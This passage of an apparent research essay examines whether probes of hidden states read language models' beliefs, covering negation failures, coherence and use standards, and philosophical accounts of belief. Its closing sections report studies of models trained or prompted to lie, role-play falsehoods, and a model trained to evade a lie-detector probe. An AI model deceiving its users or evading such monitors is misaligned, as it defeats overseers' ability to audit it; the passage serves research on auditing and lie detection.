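Not all probes fail on negation. Those of Poulis and colleagues handled it by the middle layers, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann concentrated on late layers. But the original probes had looked convincing until someone tested them on negated statements.

The second method, contrast-consistent search, uses no labels. It gives the probe a statement and its negation, and trains the two scores p⁺ and p⁻ to minimise

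loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the scores add up to one, and the second favours having one score near zero. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards extreme scores even when the model is uncertain. A probe that outputs 1 for sentences without "not" and 0 for sentences with it has a loss of zero but is right only about half the time. Something similar happened on LLaMA, where linear probes reached losses of 0.002 to 0.004 with an accuracy of 53% to 56%, and nonlinear probes at two of three layers had learned to detect the negation.

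Levinstein and Herrmann conclude from these failures that neither consistency nor labels can single out truth. The property "true and widely believed" is just as consistent as truth, because the probability that a statement has it and the probability that it lacks it also add up to one. Labels don't isolate truth because researchers can label only settled facts, which tend to be widely believed and easy to look up as well as true.

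### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and no single standard is enough. They don't conclude that models have no beliefs.

Accuracy means being right about things the model ought to know. The evidence would be high scores on new, unambiguous, settled facts, or a good Brier score if the readout gives probabilities. The test leaves out unsettled questions, such as whether humans have free will. Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. But a probe that was always right would pass the test and miss every false belief the model had. Park and colleagues trained knowledge probes on right answers, yet the probes reproduced most of Llama's wrong answers on science questions. Those probes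 look more like belief readouts than a perfect probe would.

A readout is coherent if its scores are consistent with one another. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score, and the scores of a statement and its negation should add up to one. If a coherent probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Proust was a French author", it has to give the two joined by "and" a score between 0.7 and 0.8. For multiple-choice questions, a natural equivalent is to shuffle the options and check whether the same text still gets the highest score. These checks don't require knowing the right answers. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in the models it tested. It treats a calibrated probe's probabilities as estimates of how much the model's representations support a statement,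 and doesn't assume that the model has one definite degree of belief for the probe to find.

Researchers can test for uniformity by training a probe on one subject, such as cities, and applying it unchanged to others, such as numbers or animals. Many of the probes in earlier sections failed this kind of test. Herrmann and Levinstein include the standard because a probe that needs new weights for every subject is no help where nobody knows the answers. They think better decoding methods might find a consistent pattern where a single direction doesn't, for example by reading complex sentences at later layers than simple ones.

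The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that, on most accounts, beliefs play a key role in guiding action. Researchers can test for use with steering and ablation, but the effects should extend beyond whether the model outputs "True" or "False". In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, it is raining and the model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher steers the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend the newspaper.

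The poker readout does badly by this standard, because steering the hidden states towards a particular belief changed the models' actions only weakly. But a weak effect can be hard to interpret, since beliefs guide actions only together with goals. Even a model trying to deceive someone would do better with true beliefs, so researchers can't always predict how the output should change.

### Content, computation and guidance

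Even a very accurate probe does not show where its information came from. *Before the Choice* (Sion, November 2026) separates three claims about an option that a model might have represented before answering. The *content* claim is that the hidden state carries information about the option. The *computation* claim is that the model built up that information while processing the prompt. The *causal guidance* claim is that the information helped determine the output. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a high probe score supports only the content claim. In the poker study, the predictor trained on raw information tested for computation, and the steering experiments tested for causal guidance.

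Sion studied options that a model rejects. Gemma 4 31B read descriptions of small networks of paths and chose action A or B, whichever led to the larger reward. Sion applied a probe to the hidden state just before the answer to predict the second stop on the path the model hadn't chosen. The test used pairs of related networks, and a pair counted as a success only if the probe was right on both. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used some features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%.

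Later checks showed that the probe couldn't even identify labels printed in the prompt, so its failure to detect the rejected path doesn't show that the model held no information about it. This is why one of the framework's rules is that failed detection doesn't prove absence, but shows only that the instrument found nothing in those cases.

A better probe correctly identified the second stop on the rejected path in 68.8% of pairs, but this result was also hard to interpret. Each network had only two second stops, one on each path, so knowing the one on the chosen path revealed the other. Sion built a control that predicted the stop on the chosen path and then picked the remaining one. It was right in 81.8% of pairs, so the probe might have read nothing about the rejected path and found the stop by elimination. Any question with two options has the same problem, because a readout of the chosen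 option also identifies the rejected one.

Sion then redesigned the task so that the rejected path split in two, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. A matched prompt swapped the two branches but kept the model's choice and the hidden states at the names of the two candidate stops the same. A decoder that relied only on the choice and those states would have to give the same answer to both prompts, so it could be right at most half the time.

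The redesign also exposed a mistake about chance. Sion had planned to count the pairs with two right answers and compare their share with a chance rate of 25%. But if a probe always gives opposite answers within a pair, in random order, both are right half the time. In a simulation of such a probe, the planned test reported a success every time, so Sion scored each prompt separately.

On the rejected path, the probe was right on 52.1% of prompts, which is not significantly better than chance. This failure is more informative than the first one because the same kind of probe had passed two checks. It had picked a stop on the chosen path out of twelve candidates 88.6% of the time and identified how that path continued 75.6% of the time. The failure still doesn't show that the information was absent. Accuracy on the rejected path rose to 70.3% when the rules that differed came earlier in the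 prompt, before the relevant mentions of the candidates. These later tests were exploratory and used one model.

### Can a text predictor have beliefs?

Some philosophers would say that no probe reads a language model's beliefs because the model has none. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan argues that a model's basic function is to produce likely continuations of text, and that a simple question-answering system built on one does not, properly speaking, have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text.

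*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the argument that survives this reply. A false belief is defective because it is false, whereas nothing is wrong with someone who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant and isn't. So a state counts as a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. Training on text sets a different standard, by which a state succeeds if it helps the model predict the next token. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the training text better than a true one, the states that make up the false picture would meet that standard. On this argument, even an accurate picture would not consist of beliefs, because its accuracy is only a means to prediction.

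Hofweber and colleagues accept this argument for models trained on text alone, but they see three ways truth could become a standard for a model's states. Developers can fine-tune the model with human feedback that rewards truthful answers, connect it to the world through a camera, or train it on text they chose for being true. They admit a gap in the first method, because human raters reward what they believe to be true.

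This argument depends on a model's training history, so probe accuracy can't settle it. A probe might work equally well on a model before and after fine-tuning for truthfulness, even though on this view only the fine-tuned model could have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues also point out that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, although the snow knows nothing. Similarly, a probe might let people learn an opponent's card from a hidden state without showing that the model knows the card.

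### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

The idea that an internal representation could be the model's real answer fits representationalist theories of belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, representationalists hold that believing something involves having a representation with that content in one's head or mind. Dispositional accounts instead explain belief in terms of how someone tends to act and react.

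Schwitzgebel defends an account of this kind in *Superficialism About Belief*. On this account, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted by them and to think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. An alien with all the same dispositions would believe it too, even if its brain were completely different. The relevant dispositions include dispositions to have conscious experiences, so it is uncertain whether AI systems can qualify. For them, Schwitzgebel suggests a reduced notion of belief that leaves out the conscious part. In this sense, a language model would believe that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently said so when asked and often produced text that fitted this fact when the fact was relevant to another question.

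On this account, neither the probe's top option nor a single reply is the belief. The hidden state is only part of what produces the dispositions, so a probe can at best give clues about them, and a reply is only one of the many ways they show. In the poker hand, the reply and the call both fit a belief that the card is 6. If the model had replied "6" and then folded, it would be an in-between case regardless of what a probe found in its hidden states.

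One worry is that such accounts attribute beliefs to too many things. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions of a related view, on which a system has whatever beliefs best explain its behaviour, might imply that thermometers have beliefs.

A belief should at least predict a wide range of behaviour, which Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested directly. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in a party game is secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups scored higher in a social science experiment. For each case, 16 prompts asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. The researchers assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all the responses. For yes-or-no decisions,

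log-odds of "yes" to prompt j = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z

where α_j is the prompt's bias and β_j is how strongly the response depends on the belief. If z is 0.8, its log-odds are 1.39. With a bias of −2 and a β of 1, the log-odds of "yes" are −0.61, which is a probability of 35%. A model with a steady belief of 0.8 would then usually say no to that prompt.

Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. The predictions ranked pairs of responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker models. Replacing z with two numbers didn't detectably improve the predictions. These results are evidence against the view that there is no single answer, at least for strong models in these settings, but they don't rule it out for the open models of 20 to 70 billion parameters that played poker.

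The result also weakens one of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for looking inside models. They argued that a model's behaviour offers too little evidence and that bets don't work on a system nobody can pay. Smolin and Wilder's prompts included hypothetical bets, and the strongest models responded to them consistently. Researchers could run the same test on a probe. On a dispositional account, the probe would count as reading a belief only if its score predicted the model's other responses about as well as z does.

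The models' inferred beliefs also shifted as they reasoned, so a belief may belong to one conversation more than to the model as a whole. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly argues that we talk to a virtual entity that has "quasi-beliefs" and is tied to one conversation's memory. A probe reading from one prompt might therefore give no evidence of what the model would believe in another.

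### Forecasting, knowledge and honesty

For someone forecasting what a user will see, a probe is useful only as a prediction of the emitted answer. In the poker hand, the right forecast is 6, whether or not the model believes anything about the card. A prediction probe therefore suits this purpose better than a knowledge probe.

Measuring what a model knows is harder because both readouts can be wrong about it. Hofweber and colleagues propose an output-based measure of how strongly a model believes a statement p:

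credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

One way to measure a model's credence in p is to ask it "Is it the case that p?" P(assent) is the total probability of "yes", "sure" and similar replies, and P(dissent) is the total for "no" and its equivalents. The credence depends only on these two totals, so evasive replies don't affect it. But it doesn't correct for a prompt that biases the model toward one answer. For the small Qwen model that answered YES to every logic problem, the logit-margin cut-off that best separated true conclusions from false ones corresponds to a credence of 0.95. A credence of 0.9 in that experiment therefore indicated that the conclusion was false.

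Asking the model to state a probability in words may work better. Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of their inferred beliefs, especially for the most capable models. With a strong model, a researcher can reasonably start with several differently worded questions, then check whether a probe finds anything the answers missed. Before crediting the model with that knowledge, the researcher should rule out that the probe computed it from information in the prompt, and look for signs of it in the model's other responses. Someone who only wants to know the opponent's card can skip these checks and use the probe's 17 whether or not the model knows it.

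People most want a probe for checking whether a model is honest. A model lies when it asserts something it doesn't believe, so a false output alone doesn't show that it lied. Hofweber and colleagues say that their measure fails for models that lie, since it treats the model's replies as its beliefs. Other outputs can still provide independent evidence of what the model believes. In the data used by *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. This works only if the model answers truthfully on some other occasion, so a probe would add most for a model that always lies about a subject.

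Current probes are least reliable in this situation. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to state the opposite of what they believed, and checked their beliefs by reading their chains of thought and testing them on other tasks. Two kinds of probe and a classifier based on output probabilities worked on models that had only been prompted to lie, but did much worse on these 13. Only a language model that read the chains of thought still did well, with an accuracy of 82% when truthful and lying cases count equally, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in them. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

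Role-play makes it unclear what such a detector should report. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the true and false answers came from the same character. Whether those falsehoods were lies depends on what counts as a belief. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a belief as whatever guides the model when it responds, and under that definition a conspiracy theorist's claim may be sincere. If a belief is instead what the model represents as true, the model is saying something it believes is false, though a user who asked for the character isn't deceived.

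A probe trained only on honest replies also can't distinguish the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. Developers can also train a model to evade a probe, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) did with its own readout. That paper recommends using the readout alongside other checks in an audit. In the poker hand, a reading of 17 and a reply of "6" would be a good reason to keep questioning the model. The suspicion of a bluff would be much stronger if the model kept betting as though the card were 17.
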